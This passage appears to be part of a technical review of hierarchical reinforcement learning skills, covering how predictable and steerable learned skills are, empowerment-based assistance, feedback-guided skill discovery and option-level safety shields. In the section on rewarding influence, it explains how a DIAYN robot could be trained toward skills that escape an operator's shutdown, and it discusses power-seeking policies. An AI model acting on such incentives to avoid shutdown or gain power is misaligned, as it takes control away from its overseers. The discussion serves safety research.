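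Access to an agent's internal activity may help predict what it will do. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a network's activations, and it identified the current subgoal more often than chance. They did not test whether it could forecast the agent's path.

Klissarov and colleagues claim that people can follow skills more easily than low-level actions, but they support this with an example, not a forecasting experiment. The DADS and termination critic experiments measured the skills' variability, the agent's own forecasts or its performance. They didn't test whether people or an independent model could predict what the agent would do, so they don't settle the question either.

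A direct test would show observers a state and the chosen skill, and ask them to predict the agent's route and end point before it moves. A second group would make the same predictions from the state and the agent's goal, without being told the skill. Both groups would need to be tested on unfamiliar states and new sequences of skills, since observers can memorise what a skill usually does.

### Which skill comes next

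The 77% chance that five options all go as predicted applies when the forecaster already knows which five the agent will run. If the forecaster has only an 80% chance of guessing each choice correctly, the chance of getting all five choices and results right falls to (0.8 × 0.95)⁵, or about 25%. Even if the skills were perfectly predictable, it would rise only to about 33%.

Interruption also makes the agent less predictable. If the agent has a 2% chance of abandoning its option at each step, it completes a 20-step option only 67% of the time. Even if a forecaster knows which five options the agent intends to use, the chance that all five finish and end where expected is only about 10%.

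The agent's own plan may also be a poor guide to what it will do. A DADS agent runs only the first skill in its plan before planning again, so it may never run the others. It also finds its plan by sampling, so it can choose different labels from the same state. An observer who has correctly identified the goal may still be able to predict that the ant will head towards it, even without knowing which label it will use.

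Past behaviour is most useful for predicting what an agent will do when its skills and the rule for choosing them stay fixed. If the skills keep changing, as Wayfarer's options do, the agent may choose the same option as before but act differently.

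## Steering an agent through its skills

Being able to forecast what a skill does is most useful to an operator who can also choose the skill or stop it. Researchers use the word "controllability" for several different abilities, and it helps to keep three of them apart:

- the agent's influence over its surroundings, which empowerment measures
- an operator's power to get an intended behaviour by choosing a skill label, or steerability
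- an operator's power to forbid a behaviour, or to stop one that has started

An agent can have a lot of influence while its operator has little control. Suppose a delivery robot has 64 skills, and each reliably takes it to a different place. The mutual information between skill label and destination is 6 bits, the most that 64 labels allow. But an operator who doesn't know where each skill leads has a 1 in 64 chance of picking the right one. A complete list of destinations would fix this, but the operator still couldn't keep the robot out of a room along the way or stop it before the skill ends. A lift that serves two floors can reach only two places, but anyone can send it to the right floor or press the emergency stop.

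Luan and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained METRA, which rewards skills for covering distance, on a simulated ant. Only the northern quarter of the floor counted as safe, but METRA was not given this rule and spread its skills in all directions. About 80% of the area the skills covered was unsafe.

### Rewarding the agent's influence or a person's

An agent rewarded for its own influence can get more reward by protecting that influence. Suppose an operator sometimes sends a robot trained with DIAYN back to its dock and switches it off. The robot ends up in the same state whichever skill it was running, so the discriminator can't identify the skill and the robot gets little or no reward. If some skills happen to take the robot out of the operator's reach, training will favour them.

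A related concern applies to agents with ordinary rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) measures an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. Suppose each final outcome has an independent reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The best of two outcomes is worth 2/3 on average and the best of three 3/4, so an agent that can still reach three outcomes has more power than one that can reach only two.

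The paper argues that optimal policies tend to lead to states with more power, but shows that this isn't true by definition. In one example, an action that leads to a state with power 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than one that leads to a state with power 2/3. For an agent with an ordinary reward, power is only a means and seeking it can be a detour, whereas an empowerment reward makes influence the goal.

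One alternative is to reward the agent for a person's influence. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the person's estimated empowerment to the agent's usual reward:

r = r_original + c × (person's empowerment)

The agent doesn't need to know what the person wants. In one illustration, a robot that operates four doors wrongly infers that a person wants to go through door B, when they want door C. A robot that instead maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because the person can't fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

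Du and colleagues tested this on a grid where heavy blocks, which only the agent could move, trapped a simulated person. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, and the brackets give the average number of steps in the successful ones.

| What the agent does | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
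| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal from all possible cells | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

Goal inference failed when the agent put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, so the agent got no new evidence about the person's goal. Maximising empowerment avoided this problem but took more steps.

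In another experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft at a marked site. A copilot program could change their commands but couldn't observe the site. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so Du and colleagues gave the copilot a bonus for the variance in the lander's final position over ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. They also rated their control higher (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

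The copilot helped mainly by stabilising the lander, though players' comments suggest that this gave them somewhat less sideways control. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Rewarding an agent for a person's influence can therefore reduce that influence, at least when the agent uses a crude estimate of it. The variance also doesn't isolate the person's influence, because the copilot controls the lander too.

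*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives some theoretical support for the approach by proving that, under certain assumptions, maximising a person's empowerment over a long enough horizon guarantees that person a minimum level of reward. One assumption is that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The guarantee applies to an average over possible goals, so someone with an unusual goal could still do badly.

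### Measuring steerability

Retraining can change which behaviour each label produces, so an operator who relies on an old list may get the wrong behaviour. This can happen even when the new discriminator identifies every label, because it only tests whether different labels produce different behaviours.

A direct test of steerability would start with a list of intended behaviours, written before anyone sees the skills. For each behaviour, an operator would choose a skill label and run the agent with it from several starting states. Someone who doesn't know the label would then judge whether the agent did what the operator intended. This would give a success rate for each behaviour.

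The list of behaviours to test should include ones the agent may have failed to learn. If an operator wants ten behaviours and only six have a label that works, each 95% of the time, the success rate across all ten is 57%. Testing only those six would give 95%.

The result also depends on how well the operator can choose skills. Luan and colleagues measured the ant's return on tasks that rewarded movement and penalised unsafe areas. They compared METRA with their own method, COLLIE, which uses feedback to guide skill discovery.

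| | Average skill | Best skill |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the northern quarter: METRA | −1,897 | 1,249 |
| Stay in the northern quarter: COLLIE | 1,054 | 1,460 |
| Stay inside a circle: METRA | −1,149 | 265 |
| Stay inside a circle: COLLIE | −913 | 674 |

In the northern quarter, COLLIE's average skill was far better than METRA's, but the two methods' best skills differed much less. Guidance therefore helps most when an operator can't tell which label to choose. In the circle, even COLLIE's average skill had a negative return, so choosing well still mattered.

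An operator can choose a label more easily if the labels have a known structure. In Chang and colleagues' symmetric version of METRA, rotating a label by a quarter turn rotates the ant's whole path by a quarter turn. An operator who has tested one label can therefore predict the results of three others, as long as the environment has the same symmetry.

### Guidance from videos

Another way to make skills easier to use is to influence which ones the agent learns. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, do this with four videos of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable behaviour. They train a classifier on pairs of consecutive states from the videos, and it learns to estimate the probability p that a pair comes from a desirable one. Their method, DoDont, multiplies METRA's reward by this probability:

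r = p(s, s′) × [φ(s′) − φ(s)] · z

Suppose each step moves the agent by 1 in the direction of its label. Fifty steps of running at p = 0.95 yield 47.5, while fifty steps of rolling at p = 0.05 yield 2.5.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a half cheetah and a four-legged robot. The desirable videos showed simulated robots running, and the undesirable ones showed random actions. Over four runs, DoDont's skills scored higher on running than METRA's with both robots. METRA's four-legged robot mostly rolled, while DoDont's learned to run upright and covered more ground. Guidance can therefore increase coverage when it helps the agent find a better way to move.

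Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier with a hand-written reward for running. This worked for the half cheetah but not for the four-legged robot, which has more joints to coordinate. They suggest that desirable behaviour is harder to describe in a single formula when the body is more complex.

The classifier's accuracy depends on the quality of its examples. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) trained DoDont's classifier to over 97% accuracy with expert demonstrations. When CLIP, a model that matches images with text, sorted the frames into desirable and undesirable, the classifier reached only about 70%. The automatic labels may have been too inconsistent for the classifier to learn, and an agent trained with this classifier would receive reward for some undesirable movements.

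### Guidance from recorded motions

A recording can specify a behaviour more precisely than a general example of what to do or avoid. Rho and colleagues derive their labels from recorded human motions, so a label has a meaning before the agent has learned any skills. An operator requests a motion by averaging the directions that the discriminator assigns to the recording's frames and using the result as the label.

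The operator can also control how closely the agent follows the recording. Labels sampled from a narrow range around the motion's direction produce close imitations, and a wider range produces more varied ones. The recordings included only one sidestep, to the right, but the simulated humanoid learned to sidestep in several directions.

Rho and colleagues then had the humanoid reach random goals in a 20-by-20-metre arena while sidestepping or moving backwards. The controller that chose the labels received up to 1 point for being near the goal and up to 1 for choosing a label close to that of the requested motion. Over three runs, only their method consistently kept to the requested style. When the humanoid had to move backwards and the goal was in front of it, it took a long detour to avoid turning to forward movement. CALM, an earlier imitation method, ended up ignoring the request and running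 forwards.

This shows that an agent can follow a request even when ignoring it would reach the goal faster. However, a trained controller chose the labels, so the test doesn't show how well a person could use them.

The method builds on DIAYN because METRA's reward doesn't suit repetitive motions. After a full walking cycle, the humanoid's joints return to where they started, so if the state describes only the body's pose, φ also returns to its starting value and the total reward for the cycle is zero. Rho and colleagues leave combinations of motions, such as walking while punching, to future work.

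### Guidance from named behaviours

Feedback during training can guide an agent without any recordings. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, reserve part of each label for the name of a behaviour. With four behaviours, a label might be

(0.3, −1.2, …, 0, 1, 0, 0)

The last four numbers select the second behaviour, such as a backflip, and the others select a version of it. During training, a person watches short segments of the agent's movement and either names the behaviour or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these names, and the agent receives an extra reward:

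log P(requested behaviour | state, action)

This reward is about −0.22 if the network gives the requested behaviour a probability of 0.8, and −2.30 if the probability is 0.1. The agent also receives rewards for diversity and exploration. Retraining may change which version of a backflip a label produces, but the part of the label that means "backflip" stays the same.

In many other methods, people say which of two segments they prefer. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that these comparisons become inefficient as the number of behaviours grows. Suppose half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest are divided equally among four behaviours. Naming a segment gives information about a relevant behaviour 50% of the time. In their analysis, a comparison is informative only if the first segment shows one chosen behaviour and the second doesn't, which happens about 11% of the time. With 16 behaviours,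 the figure for comparisons falls to 3%, while the figure for naming stays at 50%.

They tested both kinds of feedback with an agent that had to travel to 2 to 16 sectors of a circular room. For each method, they sampled 1,000 skills and measured how many were relevant (precision) and how much of the relevant behaviour they covered (recall). The skills trained on comparisons covered the sectors much less well once there were four or more, while the skills trained on names covered them more evenly. This comes close to testing steerability, because each label requests a particular sector, but a fixed rule judged the results.

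The main experiments used 1,400 simulated labels. In a separate test with four sectors, the researchers provided 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes. They looked at still images of the agent's path, whereas judging a robot's movements would probably require video. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside a target. The resulting skills still looked similar.

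### Guidance from good and bad examples

COLLIE uses simpler feedback. A person labels short segments as good, neutral or bad, and the agent extends these labels to other states by using METRA's φ, which places states close together if the agent can move quickly between them. Luan and colleagues assume that consecutive states are usually similarly desirable. For each state, the method finds the distance in this space to the nearest bad, neutral and good example, and calculates a weight:

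w(s) = [ exp(−d_neutral) + 2 exp(−d_good) ] / [ exp(−d_bad) + exp(−d_neutral) + exp(−d_good) ]

A state at a distance of 0.1 from a bad example, 2 from a neutral one and 4 from a good one has a weight of about 0.16. A state whose nearest example is good can have a weight close to 2. As in DoDont, the agent multiplies METRA's reward by this weight, which worked better than adding the weight to the reward.

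The method doesn't need a separate classifier, which could overfit a few labels. It also selects segments for labelling that are unlike those already labelled. Luan and colleagues prove that its classification error rate would be at most about twice the lowest possible if the number of labels grew without limit, but most of their experiments used 40 labels.

### What guidance costs

Guidance can remove harmful skills but also some harmless ones. Luan and colleagues divided the floor into cells and reported the average number of safe cells visited minus unsafe ones, and the average percentage of visited cells that were safe. The table shows how many cells of each kind the ant's skills visited, estimated from these two averages.

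| | METRA, safe | METRA, unsafe | COLLIE, safe | COLLIE, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the northern quarter | 490 | 1,920 | 1,380 | 40 |
| Stay inside a circle | 570 | 1,820 | 470 | 110 |
| Avoid four holes | 1,780 | 600 | 1,280 | 130 |

In the northern quarter task, COLLIE nearly tripled the number of safe cells visited because more of its skills went north. In the other two tasks, it avoided most of the unsafe cells but also visited fewer safe ones. The drop in safe cells was small in the circle task and may reflect variation between the five runs, but it was more than 25% in the task with holes.

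COLLIE's skills also miss the areas behind the holes. After going around a hole, the ant earns the most reward by continuing in the direction of its label, so it has no incentive to turn in behind the hole. The same thing happened with a hand-designed weight in place of the feedback, and increasing the label from two dimensions to four didn't help.

Errors in the feedback had a moderate effect. When Luan and colleagues randomised labels near the boundary of the northern quarter, the difference between safe and unsafe cells fell from 1,333 to as low as 1,084, but it hardly changed in the circle. Reducing the number of labels from 40 to 10 lowered the northern difference further, to 801. Hussonnois and colleagues found that 10% wrong labels somewhat reduced the performance of the method that uses named behaviours, while more than 50% made the skills much worse before fine-tuning.

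Most of these experiments simulated human feedback with a rule the researchers wrote. Luan and colleagues also used real people for the circle task, and the average score was 361, compared with 362 for simulated feedback. But the participants were given a description of the task, and they labelled paths drawn on a map. The test therefore shows that people can apply a stated rule about as well as a program can, but not that the method can learn preferences that are hard to put into words, which is when human feedback would be most useful.

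Guidance also discourages unsafe behaviour without forbidding it. Neither DoDont's multiplier nor COLLIE's can be negative, so an unsafe step towards the agent's target still earns a small reward. Suppose an agent has 50 steps to travel east and a hazard three steps wide is in its way. If the multiplier is 0.95 for safe steps and 0.05 for unsafe ones, going straight through earns 47 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.05 = 44.8. If going around takes five steps that make no progress east, it earns only 45 × 0.95 = 42.75, so the agent does better by crossing the hazard.

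Better feedback would not change this calculation. In one test by Luan and colleagues, a simulated car had to explore while avoiding hazards. Even with a hand-designed weight, only 37% of the cells it visited were safe.

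## Limiting an agent at the level of its options

Guidance changes how much reward a skill earns, so an unsafe route can still be rewarding. To rule a behaviour out, an operator has to restrict where the option can start, change its policy, make it stop, or leave it unchanged and check it before the agent runs it. The evidence on these approaches is thin. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes combining safety constraints with hierarchical reinforcement learning as largely unexplored.

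### Restricting where options start and stop

Suppose a warehouse robot has an option for going to the loading bay, and the operator wants to keep the robot out of a forklift lane. Removing the lane's cells from the option's initiation set isn't enough, because the set only restricts where the option can start, and a robot that starts outside the lane can still cross it. The operator would have to remove every cell from which the robot might go on to enter the lane, which requires predicting its route.

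The termination function β applies at every step, so setting it to 1 in the cells next to the lane stops the option before the robot enters. But the agent then chooses again, and might pick another option or a primitive action that leads into the lane. The operator therefore has to remove those choices at the edge of the lane too, while leaving at least one that leads away from it. Ending an option also doesn't stop a vehicle that is already moving, so a car whose driving option ends at 50 km/h still needs room to brake.

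Many methods, including option-critic, let every option start in every state. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) argues for smaller initiation sets because they save computation by giving the agent fewer options to consider in each state.

An agent can also learn its initiation sets. *LISPR* (2020) predicts whether an option will succeed from a given state and uses the prediction to decide where the option may start. This limits failure but not harm, since the robot can succeed in reaching the loading bay by crossing the lane. Klissarov and colleagues point out that if an option fails from some state while it is still improving, the agent starts it there less often, so the option gets less practice there and its initiation set keeps shrinking. One remedy is to give the agent a bonus for starting options where their policies are most likely to improve, but an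 operator may want the agent to stay away from those states.

A designer can also restrict the order of options. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets* (2017) makes the available options depend on which option has just ended and what the agent observes. This was meant to help agents that have no memory of past events, but a designer could also use it to let a bus drive off only after it has closed its doors.

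### Penalising uncertain outcomes

Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, change the option policies instead. They start from option-critic and add a penalty based on the temporal-difference error δ, which is the gap between the agent's estimate of a value and what it observes one step later. The agent maximises

Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ E[δ²]

where s₀ and o₀ are the initial state and option, and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the average error should approach zero as the agent learns, E[δ²] measures its variance. Jain and colleagues call low variance "controllability", but it describes how certain the agent is about a value and gives an operator no additional power.

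The experiment used a four-rooms grid with a patch of ice on one route to the goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 50. Each step onto the ice gave a random reward between −15 and 15, which averages zero, the same as ordinary floor. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore has no reason to avoid the ice. The random reward has a variance of 75, so with ψ = 0.05 the penalty for a first step onto the ice is 3.75, about as much return as an agent would lose by reaching a nearby goal eight steps later. Agents with the penalty mostly took the route without ice, and their returns varied less. Agents without it used both routes about equally.

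The penalty depends on variability, which isn't the same as harm. If every step onto the ice gave a reward of exactly −15, the variance would be zero, and only the ordinary reward would discourage the agent. If the ice damaged something that the reward didn't measure, neither the reward nor the penalty would reflect the damage.

The penalty also applies only to the initial state and option, and it leaves the termination gradient unchanged. Jain and colleagues assume that an option's safety comes from its own policy. They let every option start in any state and suggest restricting the initiation sets in future work.

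They then added the penalty to an Atari agent with four options and a deliberation cost. The table gives its average score over 100 games.

| ψ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

In each game, the agent scored higher with some value of ψ than with no penalty, but the best value differed between games. With a strong penalty, the agent scored almost nothing in Q\*bert. Choosing the best of several penalties for each game also biases the comparison in the method's favour. These scores measure how well the agent played, so they are weak evidence about safety.

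### Checking a whole option before it runs

A shield is a program that checks an agent's proposed actions against safety rules. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), the policy learns only from reward, and a shield simulates each action one step ahead and rejects it if it would overload a power line.

Looking only one step ahead can reveal a danger too late for the agent to avoid it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light, which may be safe at the time but leave too little room to stop when the light turns red.

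Small risks can also add up. Suppose a robot has a 40-step option for going through a busy corridor, and each step is safe with probability 0.995. A shield that accepts any step with at least a 0.99 probability of being safe would approve all 40, but the whole option is safe only about 82% of the time (0.995⁴⁰). A 60-step detour in which each step is safe with probability 0.9999 is safe 99.4% of the time.

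#### How option shielding works

Probabilistic option shielding (POS) estimates this risk for a whole option. A designer first writes safety rules, such as "moving into a cell with a pedestrian is unsafe". A logic program combines the rules with sensor readings to give p(s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The safety of an option is the expected product of these probabilities over all its steps. It satisfies

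P(s, o) = E[ p(s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P(s′, o) ) ]

The inner bracket has the same form as U(s′, o), the value of arriving in state s′ with option o still running. It contributes a factor of 1 if the option stops, because there is no further risk to count, and the safety of the remaining steps if the option continues.

Calculating P exactly requires the environment's transition probabilities. The agent instead learns an estimate, called a safety critic, from individual steps. After each step, it moves its estimate of P(s, o) towards p(s, a) times the bracketed term, evaluated at the state it reached.

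The shield then multiplies the probability of choosing each option by that option's safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

μ⁺(o | s) = P(s, o) μ(o | s) / Σ over o′ of P(s, o′) μ(o′ | s)

This reweighting makes risky options less likely without forbidding them. Suppose the robot would choose the corridor 90% of the time and the detour 10%. The new weights are 0.9 × 0.818 = 0.736 and 0.1 × 0.994 = 0.099, so the robot still chooses the corridor 88% of the time. Its overall risk falls only from 16.4% to 16.1%. A rule that rejected every option with a risk above 5% would reduce the overall risk to 0.6%. Further training could make the agent avoid the corridor if accidents reduced its reward, but the reweighting has a large immediate effect only when some options are much less safe than others.

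#### What the guarantee covers

Ascari and colleagues prove that if an option always ends within N steps, the equation for P has exactly one solution, and applying the equation repeatedly to any initial guess reaches it in at most N rounds. Both results hold because two guesses can differ only about an option that is still running, and none is still running after N steps.

The theorem shows that the option's safety is well defined. It does not limit how often the agent breaks a rule, and it applies to exact calculation, not to a neural network's estimate. Interpreting P as a probability also assumes that the per-step risks are independent once the states and actions are known. A sensor fault that hides the same pedestrian for several steps would violate this assumption.

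P also doesn't measure what happens after the option ends. An option that safely brings a car to the edge of a cliff has a safety of 1, even if every option available there is dangerous.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a guarantee that is closer to a limit on harm. The agent has a risk budget, and a shield adjusts the agent's choice of actions using a learned estimate of future cost. The paper proves an upper bound on expected cost that holds even during training. The bound depends on the accuracy of a backup critic, and individual runs can still exceed it because it limits an average.

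#### Results in a simulated city

Ascari and colleagues tested POS on two maps in LogiCity, a simulated city. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the episode ends if the agent breaks a safety rule. Half the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. The agent has four hand-written options, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one direction.

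The large map has 43 by 43 cells and includes a military zone that the agent must never enter, so the safe route is a long detour. The stochastic map has 23 by 23 cells. At each step, the agent has a 30% chance of having to repeat its previous move, so it may be unable to turn away from pedestrians in time.

The researchers trained each method ten times, for 500,000 steps each. They trained the safety critic either in advance or online, while the agent learned the task. The table shows how much POS reduced total violations compared with each baseline. The adjustable penalty is a standard method that raises or lowers the penalty for violations to keep them under a limit.

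| Baseline | Large map, online critic | Stochastic map, online critic | Stochastic map, pretrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options, no safety measure | 87% | Reduced, no figure given | Reduced, no figure given |
| Options, adjustable penalty | 83% | 80% | 99% |
| Options, fixed penalty | Baseline failed the task | 79% | 99% |
| Primitive actions, one-step shield | Baseline failed the task | 75% | 98% |

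On the large map, agents with a pretrained critic had almost no violations. POS also learned an optimal or nearly optimal route on both maps, so it became safer while still completing the task.

The same percentage can represent very different numbers of violations on the two maps. In the runs used to tune the baselines, the adjustable penalty gave an average return of 0.602 with 773 violations on the large map, and 0.717 with 77 violations on the stochastic map. The fixed penalty gave a return of 0 with 139 violations on the large map, and 0.702 with 94 on the stochastic one. If the main runs were similar, POS with an online critic still broke the rules about 130 times on the large map. The near-zero totals for the pretrained critic appear to exclude any violations during its training, and those would matter on a real street.

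The one-step shield baseline had no options, so the comparison changes both the safety measure and whether the agent has options. An agent with the four options solved the large map even without any safety measure, so the options explain much of the difference there. A fairer baseline would apply the one-step shield inside the same options.

The experiment is also an easy case for reweighting. Ascari and colleagues assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, so the logic program rates every move as safe or unsafe. On the large map, where moves are deterministic, the true safety of each option should therefore be 0 or 1, and multiplying by it has the same effect as blocking the unsafe options. The stochastic map is a better test, but neither map has a long option with a small risk at every step, like the corridor.

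A check made before an option starts also can't respond to a pedestrian who appears later. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead gives each skill a set of safety constraints that its policy must satisfy while it runs. A designer could combine the two, using the option-level check to avoid starting bad options and the step-level constraints to respond to unexpected events while an option runs.

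### Would a skill layer make oversight easier?

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people who can follow an agent's skills could also correct its decisions at that level. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The agent acts only through its skills.
2. The operator knows what each skill does.
3. This knowledge remains valid when the agent combines skills or continues to train.
4. A person can read the agent's choices in time to act on them.

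#### Acting only through skills

Many agents keep their primitive actions alongside their skills, because skills alone may rule out the best policy. Forbidding the option "go to the server room" then achieves little, since the agent can walk there one step at a time. The problem is worse for Wayfarer, which learns to reproduce useful option behaviour with primitive actions, so deleting an option late in training might leave the behaviour intact.

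The designer can remove the primitive actions, and this doesn't always reduce performance. In the NetHack experiment by Cupiał and colleagues, language models made slightly more progress with skills alone than with skills and primitive actions together. If the agent needs primitive actions for unusual cases, a shield can check those too. POS treats a primitive action as a one-step option, so it looks only one step ahead when checking that action.

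#### Knowing what each skill does

The labels that DIAYN or METRA learns have no meaning until somebody runs the skills, and a test run shows only what a skill does in the states tested. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) partly addresses this with HiSD, a method that divides recorded behaviour into segments without action labels or rewards, then groups recurring sequences into a hierarchy. The paper reports that the hierarchies from Minecraft and a similar game, Craftax, were semantically interpretable. However, even if a recorded segment is recognisable as "collect wood", a policy trained on it may do other things in a new place.

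An operator may be able to block an option without fully understanding it. A safety critic can estimate that the option is likely to break a rule, and the operator can block it on that basis even if nobody knows what the option is for. But the critic covers only the rules that somebody wrote down.

#### Recombination and further training

A skill can fail if it starts in the state where the previous skill ended. Klissarov and colleagues compare options to Hoare logic, a system for proving that programs are correct. Hoare logic describes each command by a condition that must hold before it runs and one that will hold afterwards. These correspond to an option's initiation set and termination condition. If "open the door" always ends with the door open, and "walk through" needs only an open door, a program can verify the sequence without running it. But learned options rarely have such guarantees,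 and a condition on the end state doesn't constrain what the agent does before reaching it.

Further training can change the skills themselves, as it does in Wayfarer. The simplest way to prevent this is to freeze them. In POS, an option's safety doesn't depend on the policy over options, so an agent with frozen options can keep learning which one to choose without making the safety estimates outdated. A change in the environment could still make them outdated, and a frozen skill can't improve if it turns out to be flawed.

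#### Reading the choices in time

An agent can combine well-understood skills into behavior that is hard to interpret. In the option keyboard, a method Klissarov and colleagues describe, the higher level chooses a list of weights, such as (0.7, −0.2, 0.5), and the agent follows the corresponding mixture of skills, as in the earlier combinations of eigenoptions. Someone who understands all three skills may still be unable to predict what the mixture will do. Running one named skill at a time avoids this problem but makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

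Longer options give a supervisor fewer choices to review but delay the next decision. When Lintunen and Machado disabled termination, one of Wayfarer's options navigated the game Private Eye for almost two minutes. If a two-minute task consists of two-second options, the supervisor has 60 choices to review. With one-minute options there are two, but the supervisor may have to wait a minute to correct a mistake.

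This conflict does not arise if people can also intervene between the agent's decisions. A separate monitor could watch every step and stop the option at any time, while the agent still chooses only when an option ends. But stopping must be safe. A robot halfway down a staircase may need an option for reaching the landing before it stops.

#### Which designs meet the premises

| | Acts only through skills | Effects known | Effects stay the same | Choices readable |
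|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayfarer | No | Only by inspection | No, the options keep changing | No |
| Frozen DADS or METRA skills with a controller | Yes | Partly, through forecasts or tests | Policies are fixed, but new sequences may fail | At best, a direction of travel |
| MaestroMotif | Yes | Described in words, but the policies are learned | Policies are fixed after training | Yes |
| Coded NetHack skills, used alone | Yes | Yes, from the code | The code is fixed, but results vary | Yes |
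| Street options used with POS | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the maps tested | Yes |

The designs that come closest to meeting all four premises use skills that people wrote. An agent that discovers its own skills could come closer if its designer froze those skills, tested and named each one, and withheld the primitive actions.
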